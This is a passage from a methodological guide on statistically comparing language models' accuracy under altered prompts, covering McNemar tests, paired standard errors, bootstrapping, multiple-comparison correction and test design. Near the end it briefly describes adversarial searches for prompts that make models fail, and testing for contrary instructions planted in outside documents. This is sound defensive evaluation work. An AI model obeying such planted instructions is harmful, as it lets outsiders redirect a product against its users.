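| 500 | MATH-500 | ±2.6 points |
| 1,319 | The GSM8K test set | ±1.6 points |

Halving the interval takes four times as many problems. The formula fails when accuracy is near 100%. If a model solves all 100 problems, the formula gives an interval of ±0, yet a model with a true accuracy of 98% would get a perfect score about 13% of the time. The Wilson interval, which most statistics software includes, handles such cases better.

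The calculation also assumes that the problems are independent, which several versions of one story are not.

### Comparing answers problem by problem

Comparing separate confidence intervals for clean and altered accuracy wastes information, because both scores come from the same problems. A problem's difficulty moves both scores in the same direction, so it has little effect on the drop between them, which depends only on the answers that change between right and wrong.

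*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark, illustrates the method with a prompt change meant to help the model rather than harm it. The study added statements about how to apply the relevant knowledge, then counted how many wrong answers became right and how many right answers became wrong. On one set of 78 questions, six of GLM-4.7's answers became right and two became wrong.

An exact McNemar test calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If each of the eight changed answers were equally likely to go either way, there would be 2^8 = 256 equally likely patterns. In 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 of them, at most two answers go from right to wrong. Doubling this to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives 74/256, or 29%, so the six fixed answers are weak evidence that the statements helped. On another set, of 209 questions, the split was 18 to 5 and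 the probability was about 1%.

The same test can compare two models on one set of problems. *Reasoning is topologically simple* (2026) lists scores of 28 out of 30 for Kimi K3 and 23 out of 30 for GLM-5.3 on AIME problems. This gap is weak evidence that Kimi is better. Even if GLM failed both problems that Kimi failed, the models differ on only five problems, all in Kimi's favour, and chance would produce a 5 to 0 split in one direction or the other 6% of the time. If the two models failed different problems, the evidence is weaker still.

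For the size of a drop, let *b* be the number of answers that the alteration breaks and *c* the number that it fixes. The drop is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

√( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ) / *n*

Suppose a model solves 900 of 1,000 original problems and 840 of the altered versions, failing 80 it had solved and solving 20 it had failed. Its accuracy drops by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of ±1.9 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different problems would widen the interval to ±2.9 points.

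### Testing whether two drops differ

The developer's real question is whether model A loses less than model B, and separate significance tests of the two drops can't answer it.

The direct method is to give each model a change score on each problem: 1 if the alteration turned a right answer wrong, −1 if it turned a wrong answer right, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting A's score from B's gives a difference *D* for each problem. The average of *D* is B's drop in accuracy minus A's, and its standard error is the standard deviation of *D* divided by √*n*.

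Suppose the alteration turns 40 of A's right answers wrong and 10 of its wrong answers right on a set of 500 problems, a drop of 6 points. For B, the figures are 65 and 15, a drop of 10 points. If the two models' changes are unrelated, the 4-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of about ±4.4 points, so the true difference could be zero. The developer would need about 1,200 problems for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Fewer problems would be enough if the alteration tends to make both models fail on the same ones.

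Bootstrapping can also produce the interval, and it works for relative drops too. The developer repeatedly resamples the problems with replacement and recalculates the difference between the models. Each time a problem is drawn, both models' answers to every version of it must be included. The middle 95% of the recalculated differences form the interval.

A developer who tests many alterations will find some differences by chance. Długosz and colleagues corrected for this with the Holm–Bonferroni method. With five alterations, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05/5 = 0.01, the next below 0.05/4 = 0.0125, and so on until one fails.

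### Running the test

The developer should collect several hundred problems from the product's own records, or write new ones that resemble them, and have a person check every answer. The problems should match real use in length, subject and language. Robustness tests now exist for languages other than English, such as *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) for Bangla, but these are public too. In a multiple-choice test, the right option should not stand out by its form. An automatic check in *KLEAR* flagged a question whose right answer was the only long and detailed option, and the revision gave all four options the same form.

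Typing errors, rewording and irrelevant facts are alterations worth testing for almost any product. Contrary instructions are worth testing if the product reads documents from outsiders. Errors in numbers need a separate category, because a model can't recover a quantity that is no longer in the text. For the other categories, someone who hasn't seen the original problems should solve the altered ones. If an answer has changed or become ambiguous, the developer should remove that problem for both models.

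Both models should run as they would in the product, with the same host, precision, system prompt, temperature, reasoning effort and limit on answer length. If the product corrects spelling before the text reaches the model, the test should include that step, because it can introduce errors of its own. The repair program in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, for example, had a false-repair rate of 22% to 25%.

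At a temperature above 0, each model should answer every problem several times. But consistent answers to an unchanged prompt don't show that a model is robust. In one of the *MAWILE* tests, Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict less than 0.5% of the time when given the same text again, but 14% to 16% of the time after a harmless alteration.

If someone might attack the product deliberately, the developer should search for prompts that make each model fail, as well as testing a fixed set of altered problems. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, attackers who could query the model and select the best sentence succeeded more often than those who couldn't, for every model and subject in the comparison. The search should use the same list of changes and the same maximum number of attempts for both models, with a control that repeats the unchanged question equally often. A limit on attempts suits a product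 that outsiders can reach only through a website, because each attempt is a request that the developer can limit. If attackers can download the weights and practise in private, it is more realistic to give both searches the same amount of computation. Prompts found on one model may be worth trying on the other, but each model still needs its own search.

A poor scoring program can distort a comparison more than an attack does. On 100 GSM8K answers from Llama 3.1 8B, Srivastava and colleagues' human graders counted 81 as right, while a widely used evaluation program counted 22 and the team's own answer-reading program counted 84. The required answer format can also affect models unequally. Golsefid told three closed models to solve each problem step by step but to reply with only a data object containing the final number. A reasoning model such as o4-mini can work through the steps before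 it replies, but GPT-4o-mini can't, so part of the gap between the two may come from the format.

The developer should record clean accuracy, attacked accuracy, and the absolute and relative drops between them, but decide before the test which measure to use to choose a model. For most products, that will be attacked accuracy.

Refusals, cut-off answers and unreadable replies need their own columns. Here are invented results for two models on 100 altered problems:

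| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 84 | 80 |
| Wrong answer | 11 | 4 |
| Refusal | 3 | 12 |
| Cut off or unreadable | 2 | 4 |

Model A is more accurate, but Model B could still be the better choice if the product passes the last two kinds of outcome to a member of staff. Model A would then send 11 wrong bills and leave 5 orders for staff to work out by hand, while Model B would send 4 wrong bills and leave 16 orders. B is better if a wrong bill costs the company more than about one and a half times as much as handling an order by hand.
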